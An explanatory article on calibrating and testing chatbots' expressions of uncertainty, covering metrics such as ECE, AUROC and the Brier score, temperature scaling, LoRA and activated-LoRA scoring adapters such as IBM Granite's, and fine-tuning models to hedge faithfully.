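# Can a chatbot's expression of uncertainty be trained and tested separately from its base model?

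## Base models, chatbots and the meaning of calibrated confidence

Current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and compute the probability that each possible token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. Their answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer can read exactly like a right one. A chatbot can therefore indicate how likely its answer is to be right, for example with a percentage, a "probably" or an "I don't know". Any such indication, in or beside the answer, is an uncertainty signal. A signal that the model writes itself, as a number or in words, is the model's stated confidence.

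Developers can add or change a chatbot's expression of uncertainty long after building the base model. They can train a small add-on, train the whole model further, change its instructions, or add a second model alongside it. Whether they can train and test that expression separately from the base model depends on how the chatbot's parts fit together and on what it means for confidence to be accurate.

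### The parts of a chatbot

Developers first pretrain a network, starting from random parameters, to predict each next token in very large collections of text. The result is a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Given a question, a base model may continue with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then turn the base model into a chatbot through post-training, using examples, human preferences or rewards.

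Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative scale of the training stages. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), documents each stage, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the quantities for the version with 7 billion parameters. Pretraining used 6 trillion tokens. A second round, called "midtraining", added 100 billion more, and a third extended the length of text the model can handle. Post-training of the "Think" variant, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked examples produced by two other models. Preference tuning then used about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts, with rewards for outputs that a program could check.

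Two more layers, the system prompt and the inference settings, apply only when someone uses the chatbot. The system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps start every conversation with one, which Anthropic periodically revises. These revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, so the same model runs under different instructions in the apps and through the API. Inference settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities and how much reasoning it allows before the answer.

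An uncertainty signal can enter at any of these levels. Token probabilities are present from pretraining onwards, and the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer is the model's probability of writing exactly that string. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. Researchers have to elicit stated confidence with a prompt and interpret hedges and refusals. Chatbot users normally see only the text, and post-training shapes much of how that text sounds. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes the guideline "Express uncertainty", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A system prompt can also request hedges, and software outside the model can compute a score and print it next to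 the answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise earlier findings that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training harms their calibration even when it makes their answers more accurate. They attribute this partly to the fact that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training towards high scores favours confident guesses.

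### Calibration and discrimination

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the definition that most later work uses. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a share p of the answers given with that confidence is correct. For example, of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single answer given at 70% confidence can't show that 70% was a mistake, whether it is right or wrong.

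The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups by confidence, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. Within each group, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. Then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where the sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group and N the number of all answers. Zero is perfect.

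Discrimination, which is distinct from calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

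The Brier score mixes the two. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

An example with ten answers shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose systems A and B give the same ten answers, six of which are right. System A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 90% to five answers, all of which are right, and 30% to the other five, one of which is right.

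| System | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B: 90% on five, 30% on five | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

A has one group, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. For B, the 90% group is right 100% of the time and the 30% group is right 20% of the time. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.10. Of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, B ranks 20 correctly and ties on 4. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. B's Brier score is (5 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.09.

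A is perfect by ECE and B is flawed, but B is more useful to a reader who has time to check only five answers. Checking the ones B marks as doubtful will find all four errors. With A, the reader has to choose five at random and will find two errors on average. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to give accurate confidence, warns that a model can look well calibrated by predicting its average accuracy every time, even though those predictions carry no information about which answers are wrong.

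The Brier score ranks the two systems correctly because, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on the share of right answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both systems. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy, and it is subtracted from the score. System A has no resolution and scores 0.24. System B's groups each lie 0.4 away from the overall 60%, which gives a resolution of 0.4² = 0.16. Its calibration error adds 0.01, so its score is 0.24 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.09.

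Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how predictions are grouped. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. If one paper reports an ECE of 0.05 and another reports 0.08, the difference may therefore be due entirely to the grouping.

### Recalibration and the two uses of temperature

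System B's remaining fault is easy to fix by recalibration, which means using graded answers to fit a rule that maps raw confidence to corrected confidence, without changing the model. A rule that replaces 90% with 100% and 30% with 20% brings System B's ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.08. The AUROC stays at 0.92 because the order of the answers has not changed. Recalibration can't help System A, which gives every answer the same confidence, because a rule could only replace that number with another. Ten answers are also too few for fitting a rule in practice. Guo and colleagues require a held-out set of graded examples and assume that later questions come from the same distribution. If the questions change, the rule may no longer fit.

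Isotonic regression, the more flexible of two common methods, fits a step function that never decreases to the graded answers. It chooses the edges and heights of the steps to minimise the squared difference from the outcomes. It can make two different confidences equal, but it can't reverse their order.

A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and then converts these scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single adjustable number, T, before that conversion. If two options have logits of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88%. At T = 2 the logits become 1 and 0, and the first option's probability falls to 73%, which is still the higher of the two. Guo and colleagues tried this on an image-recognition network with an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. They found similar gains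 on most of their other networks, which suggests that much of the miscalibration was uniform overconfidence.

Temperature scaling is useful for the question of separability because it never changes the top option. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that it is the only linear transformation of the logits with this guarantee. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) adds that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, as does any rescaling that preserves order. The AUROC result is exact for two options. With more, the scaled probability of the top option also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the others, so two questions can occasionally swap places in the ranking.

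The same arithmetic is also used to generate text, which often causes confusion. When a chatbot writes, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, after a *sampling* temperature has sharpened or flattened them. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish fitting the temperature to labelled data, which is done for calibration, from a user or developer setting it by hand to make generated text more or less varied. Fitted temperature scaling changes the number attached to an existing answer, whereas a new sampling temperature changes which tokens come out and so can change the answer.

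Kadavath and colleagues used temperature to recalibrate a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the outputs people prefer. The model's probabilities over multiple-choice options looked very badly calibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. The researchers added that heavier training of this kind might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

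### Three senses of "separate"

People who call an uncertainty signal separate from the model can mean quite different things.

Training a chatbot's expression of uncertainty separately may mean training the confidence signal without changing the answers. Temperature scaling of finished answers always leaves them unchanged. Further training of the answering model does not guarantee this, because any change to its parameters can alter its answers, and developers would have to compare the answers before and after to find out whether it did. They can avoid this problem by keeping the original model for answering and using the retrained copy only for confidence.

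They may mean that the signal draws its information from something other than the answering model, such as a second model that reads only the question and the answer, or a record of which topics went wrong in the past. A temperature-scaled probability does not meet this definition, even though the scaling leaves the answers unchanged, because all its information comes from the model's own logits. How much information an outside source misses depends on whether the answering model has privileged knowledge, meaning information in its internal states about its likely errors that another model cannot recover.

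Or they may mean that someone can evaluate the signal apart from the model. This is easy in one respect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the standard measures need only a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each answer, and that most benchmarks already supply both. Nobody needs access to the parameters. Yet none of the nine technical reports and model cards they reviewed, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported calibration. The evaluation still depends on the model, however, because the marks are for one system's answers. If System B's confidences were attached to a chatbot that got a different six questions right, every figure in B's row of the table would change or stay the same only by coincidence. Some researchers instead measure faithfulness, the agreement between how sure an answer sounds and how consistently the model gives it when asked again.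 This requires no marks, but it depends even more on the model, which has to answer each question repeatedly.

### The first attempts, 2022

Three papers from 2022 set the pattern for much of the later work, and they differ on all of these points.

In *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues worked with BlenderBot, a chit-chat model with 2.7 billion parameters. On trivia questions it was right 4.8% of the time and sounded confident in 29% of its answers. They built a pipeline in which BlenderBot first answered the question. A correctness model, a small network that used BlenderBot's internal states, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Finally, a fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot rewrote the answer, with a control token in its input that set the wording to confident if the estimate was above 0.375 and doubtful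 otherwise. When asked what kind of animal a garron is (a pony), the original model answered without hedging that it was a type of lizard. The pipeline gave the same wrong answer but added "I'm not sure, but I think" at the start.

The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% with BlenderBot alone to 38.9% with the pipeline. Overall accuracy moved from 4.8% to 5.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. But by the paper's human ratings, BlenderBot gave 1,062 of its 3,793 test answers confidently and the pipeline only 72. Confident answers that were also right therefore fell from about 145 to 28, and the pipeline hedged on most of what BlenderBot got right.

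Mielke and colleagues needed a second version to keep the content of the answers mostly fixed. In the first, the control token governed only the tone, and just 57% of the originally right answers stayed right when the researchers forced confident wording. Feeding the original answer back in as part of the input raised this to 88%. Stable overall accuracy alone would have been weak evidence that the answers were mostly unchanged, because some answers can turn wrong while others turn right.

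BERT, a separate language model that saw only words and none of BlenderBot's internal states, predicted errors about as well as the small network it replaced. The calibration errors, both below 0.02, are not very informative here, because a constant guess of 5% would also score near zero on a model that is right 5% of the time. A better comparison is the average negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome shrinks. It was 0.165 for the small network, which used the internal states, and 0.164 for BERT, against roughly 0.19 for the constant guess. Both predictors had learned something, but the internal states gave no visible advantage.

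An alternative to an external recalibrator is to train the language model itself. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) sort the field by this division in their survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. They wanted it to express uncertainty in words because token probabilities measure uncertainty about a string, so a model may give a low probability to each phrasing of a true claim that can be phrased in many ways.

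"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" describes an experiment in which GPT-3 answered about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and was then fine-tuned to write a confidence after each answer. Each training label was GPT-3's accuracy on that *type* of problem, so an easy sum in a hard category received a low label. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the written confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 for the token probability of the answer and 0.34 for a constant confidence. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant at 0.153 and worse than the token probability at 0.104. People remember the paper for showing that a model can learn to state calibrated confidence in words, but the skill transferred well to only one of these two new subjects.

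Lin and colleagues held the answers fixed at what the original GPT-3 had produced. This let them measure the confidence signal cleanly, but it means the answers stayed the same by design. They thought the training was unlikely to improve the arithmetic much, and they did not need to find out whether the fine-tuned model would still give the same answers. To examine where the information came from, they also trained a simple statistical model on surface features such as the number of digits. It did clearly worse than a comparable run of the fine-tuned model on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127) and almost as well on the questions with several answers (0.297 against 0.290). Some of the signal was probably information about which sums are hard for GPT-3, which anyone could learn by seeing which ones it got right.

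Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested how much base models of up to 52 billion parameters could report without such training. They sampled an answer from the model, showed it that answer with the options "True" and "False", and measured the probability it gave to "True". These probabilities were poorly calibrated and clustered near 50% when the prompt contained no examples, but became reasonably calibrated with twenty worked examples. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination, as one would expect if the model already had the information and the prompt mainly adjusted the scale of the probabilities.

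In a second set of experiments they trained the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, graded them, added a new output to the network and fine-tuned the whole network on the grades. The copy that estimated confidence therefore had different weights from the model that had answered. On new trivia questions the AUROC was 0.86. On arithmetic, which was not in the predictor's training data, the AUROC was 0.93 and the Brier score 0.19. After training that included arithmetic, the figures were 0.99 and 0.04. The trivia-trained predictor had ranked the arithmetic questions nearly correctly, but the probabilities it gave them were inaccurate. On a task of completing passages of fiction its ranking was poor too, with an AUROC of 0.61.

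A predictor of this kind could be measuring how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and trained each to predict which questions it would answer correctly and which the other would. For model A's answers, the AUROC was 0.863 whether the predictor started from A or B. For model B's answers, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. The two models shared an architecture and some of their data, and they got many of the same questions right, so this was not a strong test. Still, starting from a model's own parameters improved the AUROC for predicting its errors by at most 0.026.

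## An add-on adapter that scores the model's answers

Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned an entire copy of their model to predict its errors, so anyone using their method has to store and run a second network as large as the first. An adapter can do the same job with a small set of extra weights that are switched on only for scoring. The answering model keeps its original weights.

### Low-rank adapters

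Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the internal representation of each token. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction Δ:

W′ = W + Δ, where Δ = BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The dimension they share, r, is the adapter's rank. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Training adjusts only B and A, so removing Δ restores the original model exactly.

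While Δ is applied, however, the model computes differently and may give different answers. Whether an adapter changes the answers therefore depends on when the software applies it.

### Training an adapter on graded answers

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained adapters that only score answers. They used the base and chatbot versions of three open models: LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B.

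The original model first answers about 20,000 questions drawn from 16 benchmark datasets. It always picks the most probable next token, so each question gets one fixed answer. The researchers then grade the answers, using a stronger language model to compare free-text answers with the reference. They show the model each question with its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and offer two options that stand for "no" and "yes". Training adjusts the adapter so that the option matching the grade becomes more probable. After training, the probability of "yes" is the confidence score. The researchers set aside 2,000 graded examples to correct the scores by temperature scaling.

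Training also includes a penalty that grows as the adapted model's predictions diverge from the original model's. The penalty doesn't affect the answers, which the original model wrote without the adapter, but it does improve the adapter's scores. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 29.9% without the penalty and 10.8% with it, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. The penalty therefore helped mainly by bringing the probabilities closer to the actual rate of correct answers, and it did little to help the adapter tell right answers from wrong ones.

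Kapoor and colleagues compared the adapter with methods that need no such training. They tested mainly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. When they asked the models for a percentage, or for a true-or-false verdict on their own answers, the scores were poorly calibrated on the open-ended questions, and the more capable models were no better calibrated than the weaker ones. The more capable models' scores were slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but the best of them still did much worse than the weakest model with an adapter, LLaMA-2 7B. Another method drew ten answers to each question and measured how many agreed in meaning. Its scores could be well calibrated, but they were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

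About 1,000 graded answers were enough for the adapter to beat the simpler methods. It did almost as well with 1,000 as with 20,000, and the gains from adding more shrank after about 5,000. A developer could grade 1,000 answers by hand, which makes the method practical in specialised fields where no benchmark exists.

The adapter also worked on questions unlike those in training. The training set contained almost no social science, yet the adapter did about as well on those subjects as on the others. Adapters trained on open-ended questions worked on multiple-choice ones, and the reverse also worked but was harder. On a set that mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, the adapter gave the unanswerable ones lower confidence than the untrained true-or-false method did.

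Kapoor and colleagues regard the need for two sets of weights as a drawback and would prefer one model that both answers and scores without switching. But the switching is useful for a developer who wants the answers to stay the same, because it guarantees this.

### The limits of frozen features

A probe is even more separate from the model than the adapter. It is a small network that takes the numbers in the model's last layer as input and leaves the model frozen. Kapoor and colleagues trained one on the same graded answers. It beat the methods that used no grades on multiple-choice questions, but it did worse than the adapter on open-ended ones, even when the probe was trained on open-ended questions and the adapter only on multiple-choice questions.

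To find out what the probe was using, the researchers replaced the model's features with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a general-purpose text model produces to represent meaning. Classifiers trained on these embeddings did about as well as the probe, so the probe had apparently gained little from the answering model beyond what was in the text of the question and answer. Mielke and colleagues had found much the same with BlenderBot, where a separate model given only the words did as well as a network given the internal states.

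Both kinds of scorer might be learning only which topics the model tends to get wrong. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by training an adapter on the original grades after swapping the model's answers for incorrect ones. Because the grades no longer matched the answers, the adapter could learn only which questions tended to cause errors. It performed about as well as the probe and much worse than an adapter trained on the real answers. Recognising hard questions therefore accounts for a good part of the scorers' performance, but the normal adapter also assesses the answer itself.

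The probe is weak even though the frozen model's pretrained weights probably already contain most of the relevant knowledge. The adapter starts from the same weights, and it could hardly learn the contents of 57 subjects from a thousand grades. More likely, it changes the computation enough to bring existing knowledge to the output. A layer placed on top of the finished computation can use only what the last layer contains. Complete detachment therefore weakens performance, at least for a small network reading a single layer. An adapter avoids some of that loss by changing how the network processes the text, but it still needs the whole network to run.

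### IBM's Granite uncertainty adapters

IBM has released adapters of this kind for Granite, its family of open language models. The model card for an early version, IBM Research's *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct*, describes a LoRA adapter for a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. IBM calls this chatbot the "base model", although it has already been through post-training. Getting an answer and a score takes three steps:

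1. The chatbot answers the question with the adapter off.
2. The software adds a marker that opens a turn for a special "certainty" role, and switches the adapter on.
3. The adapted model writes a digit from 0 to 9, which the software converts to a percentage: 0 means 5%, 1 means 15%, and so on up to 95%.

The adapter can also score a question before the chatbot answers it. The software then has to delete the score before the chatbot generates its answer, because leaving the score in the conversation could change that answer.

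In an older version, the adapter was less separate from the model. In the sample code on the card for IBM Research's *Granite 3.0 8B Instruct*, the adapter was already on while the model wrote its answer. IBM Research described it as "lightly tuned" to behave much like the original, and required a particular system prompt for the scores to be calibrated. Users had to trust that the adapter had barely changed the answers. In the 3.2 version, the adapter is off while the chatbot writes its answers, so it doesn't change them.

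#### Thermometer, the source of the scores

Kapoor's adapters learned directly from grades, while IBM's learned to reproduce the model's own confidence after it was recalibrated with the method in *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary temperature scaling needs graded examples from the task at hand, and chatbots are constantly given tasks that have none. Thermometer is a small auxiliary network that predicts a suitable temperature from the questions alone.

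For each question n, the network takes the language model's last-layer features, xₙ, and outputs a number g(xₙ). The temperature for the task is the average over its N questions:

T = (1/N) Σ g(xₙ)

Shen and colleagues train the small network on many tasks with known answers. They divide the language model's logits by the predicted temperature and adjust the network to make the correct answers as probable as possible. The language model stays frozen, and its top answer to a multiple-choice question never changes. For free-text answers, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and rescale the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

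In the main test, Shen and colleagues trained Thermometer on 56 of the 57 MMLU subjects, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. These were the average results for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B:

| Method | Graded examples from the new subject? | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 0.260 |
| One temperature fitted to the other subjects | No | 0.119 |
| Thermometer | No | 0.078 |
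| Temperature scaling on the new subject | Yes | 0.062 |

Thermometer reduced the error in all 57 subjects, and it beat ordinary temperature scaling whenever fewer than about 30 graded examples were available. On free-text questions, its error was only slightly lower than with a single borrowed temperature (0.065 against 0.071). A Thermometer trained on the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13-billion and 70-billion versions, which suggests that models in a family tend to be overconfident in similar ways.

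Because Thermometer applies one temperature to a whole task, it can't do much to improve the ranking of answers within that task. For yes-or-no scores, it leaves the ranking unchanged. A Granite adapter that copied its teacher perfectly would have the same ranking as the teacher. Its advantage would be that it can score a single answer without a batch of questions from the same task.

#### What the Granite scores mean

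IBM Research defines the score by the usual standard of calibration, which applies to groups of answers. It warns in the card that the scores should do well overall on realistic questions but may be surprising on individual questions designed to trip the model up. Users may also find the scores oddly moderate, according to the card, because the adapter has to extrapolate from related questions in its training data, and extreme confidence is seldom justified for a calibrated scorer. An answer such as "I don't know" can receive a very low score even when it is the appropriate reply, because it doesn't correctly answer the question.

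The card reports an average ECE of 0.064 for the adapter and 0.20 for the original model on MMLU, which was not in the training data. The adapter's worst subject had an ECE of 0.10, against 0.60 for the original. The Granite 3.0 card has the same figures, including the 89% accuracy, so they may not be new measurements of the 3.2 adapter. Neither card gives an AUROC, so the figures don't show how well the adapter picks out errors within a subject.

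IBM Research restricts the adapter to scoring answers from Granite 3.2 8B Instruct, generated with or without the adapter, because it considers certainty an intrinsic property of a model. Kapoor and colleagues had found that an adapted Mistral could score LLaMA-2's answers better than LLaMA-2 could, so the restriction may reflect how IBM trained this adapter more than a general limit. In the model card, IBM also labels the adapter experimental and advises against using it in real deployments.

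The current versions are in IBM's *Granite Core Library*, which in May 2026 offered uncertainty adapters for Granite 4.0 micro and for the 3-billion, 8-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Granite 4.1. The library's main card keeps the same definition of calibration but gives no error figures for the newer adapters. IBM Research's announcement, *Building AI more like software*, compares adapters to the modules of ordinary software, which separate teams can build, test and replace. IBM calls such a module an "intrinsic", meaning a function with a defined input and output. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics* (2025) notes that this definition does not require an adapter. IBM could therefore replace the scorer with something quite different, and applications that use it would not need to change.

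### Activated LoRA

An ordinary LoRA scorer has to process the whole conversation again because its altered weights change the internal representation of every earlier token. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by applying the altered weights only from the point where the software calls the adapter.

The method relies on how attention works. In each attention layer, the model multiplies a token's representation by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and uses the result to set how much of each token's value it takes in. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the software stores them in the KV cache.

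With X for the token representations, ordinary LoRA computes all the keys as

K = X(W + Δ)

Activated LoRA splits the text at the call:

K before the call = X_before W
K after the call = X_after (W + Δ)

Queries and values follow the same pattern. The original model's keys and values for the question and answer therefore stay unchanged, and the adapter reads them from the cache.

Neither kind of adapter changes the text of a finished answer, provided that the original model wrote it. Activated LoRA also leaves the answer's internal representation unchanged, so after scoring, the original model can resume from its own cache at the point where the adapter began, unaffected by the scoring. Later replies may still change if the software keeps the score in the conversation, because the model will read it.

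This restriction makes the adapter's task harder. An ordinary LoRA adapter can change how the model represents the question and answer to bring out whatever is relevant to the score, while an activated one can only use the existing representation. Greenewald and colleagues found that activated adapters consistently needed a higher rank to perform well, with 32 usually sufficient. At that rank, the activated uncertainty adapter for Granite 3.2 had an average test error of 0.49 steps on the ten-step scale, against 0.50 for ordinary LoRA, so both were off by about five percentage points. These errors measure how closely the adapters reproduced the Thermometer-based scores they were trained on, not how well they predicted whether an answer was right.

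The result may still help explain Kapoor's finding about frozen features. Like the probe, an activated adapter can't change the original representation of the answer, but it can read the keys and values at every layer and process them with the rest of the network. The probe may therefore have done poorly because it read one layer with a small network, rather than because the representation was frozen. This evidence is indirect, because the scores that the activated adapter had to copy came from the frozen model.

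IBM's *granite-switch-4.1-8b-preview*, released in May 2026, packs twelve activated adapters into a single file with the chatbot. A control token in the input selects which adapter applies from that position onwards. Each adapter receives the earlier text only through the original model's representation, and the developers train each one independently. The scorer's weights stay separate from the chatbot's, even though they ship together.

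### Transfer to new subjects and new ways of asking

A separately trained signal is more useful if the training carries over to situations the developers did not anticipate. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Unlike the Granite scorer, their fine-tuned models wrote both the answer and the confidence.

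The researchers sampled several answers to each training question and measured the share that agreed with the most common one. They used the accuracy of answers with that level of agreement as the confidence label. For example, if answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time, the label would be about 60%. The training target for the answer itself was the model's most common answer, whether or not it was right.

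The improvement was large on new questions from the subjects used in training. For GPT-4.1-mini on school mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. In a separate experiment, the researchers used raw agreement between samples as the label, without converting it to accuracy. The AUROC was about the same but the ECE was 0.27 higher on average, which suggests that the grades improved calibration but had little effect on how well the scores ranked answers.

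Results were more mixed on three test sets from outside the training subjects: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medicine) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results before training, after training on confidence in single answers, and after adding a second task, described below.

| Test set | ECE before | ECE, single answers | ECE, both tasks | AUROC before | AUROC, single answers | AUROC, both tasks |
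|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Training on single answers improved the ranking on all three sets, but it made calibration on TruthfulQA worse. This may be because the original model was badly overconfident on the training questions and much less so on TruthfulQA, so learning to lower its confidence in general would have lowered it too far on TruthfulQA. A developer can't assume that a confidence scale learned on one subject will be well calibrated on another.

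In the second task, the model chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Steyvers and colleagues found that training on either this task or giving percentages did not reliably improve performance on the other, although both seem to call for the same information. They concluded that the models had learned a separate routine for each task rather than one underlying sense of certainty. Training on both tasks gave broader gains, as the table shows, although Llama was worse at choosing between questions than after training on that task alone. Developers therefore have to test each way of expressing confidence that users will see, because fine-tuning for one is poor evidence about another.

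Average accuracy rose by only 0.01 after the fine-tuning, a change that could be due to chance. This is weaker than the guarantee Granite users get by switching the adapter off, because here the retrained model wrote every answer.

### LoRA, steering and recalibration compared

Developers also use LoRA adapters that affect the answers themselves. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) compared several methods on seven open models, using the probability the model gave its own answer as its confidence. They trained their LoRA adapters on correct answers to questions, rather than on grades of the model's own answers, and kept the adapters on while the model answered.

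Steering, one of the alternatives, doesn't train the model's weights. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on ambiguous sentences and on clear rewrites of the same sentences, and took the average difference as a direction that represents ambiguity. They then added a multiple of this direction to the model's activity while it processed a question. Their own method, DART, combines the two ideas by training a LoRA adapter while penalising changes in the model's activity that fall outside the ambiguity directions.

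The calibration errors below are for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions that often have more than one reading. They use a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on how answers are grouped.

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Steering | 0.458 |
| LoRA | 0.127 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

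Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on correct answers, and the ambiguity directions added a smaller gain. LoRA and DART were nearly equal (0.777 and 0.778) on a second measure, which also reflects how useful the confidence is for deciding when to trust an answer. When the models stated their confidence as a number instead, that confidence was much less calibrated and generally improved less.

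The fine-tuning also changed the answers. Their overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.554 in the original model to 0.628 with LoRA and 0.596 with DART. This makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement in calibration came from changes in the model's confidence rather than in what it got right.

Nikas and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and two similar recalibration methods. All four substantially reduced calibration error without changing any answers, and combining them with LoRA or DART often brought further gains. A developer whose model is simply overconfident can therefore start with recalibration, which needs graded answers but no change to the model. A scoring adapter is more worthwhile when the existing confidence ranks answers poorly, since rescaling can't fix a poor ranking.

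## Fine-tuning a model to add hedges without changing its answers

A scoring adapter produces a number, which other software has to pass on to the reader. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to express uncertainty in the answer itself, with a hedge such as "likely" or "possible". Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), changes the weights of the model that answers, so it can't guarantee unchanged answers the way switching off an adapter can. They designed the training data so that a model that learned it perfectly would still give the same mix of answers.

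The aim is faithfulness and not calibration, so FUT needs no graded answers.

### Measuring faithfulness

The measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, who compare two numbers. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to a claim, judging only by its wording. Confidence is the share of further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. They drew 20 further answers to each question and used a language model to judge both the wording and the contradictions. For an answer that makes one claim:

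faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

For an answer with several claims, they average the gap over the claims.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the chatbot replies "It opened in 1932". When asked 20 more times, it answers 1932 ten times and gives other years ten times. The reply's decisiveness is 1 because it contains no hedge, and the confidence is 0.5 because half of the further answers agree with it, so the faithfulness is 0.5. "It possibly opened in 1932" would have a faithfulness close to 1 if readers take "possibly" to mean about 50%. Neither faithfulness score depends on when the bridge really opened.

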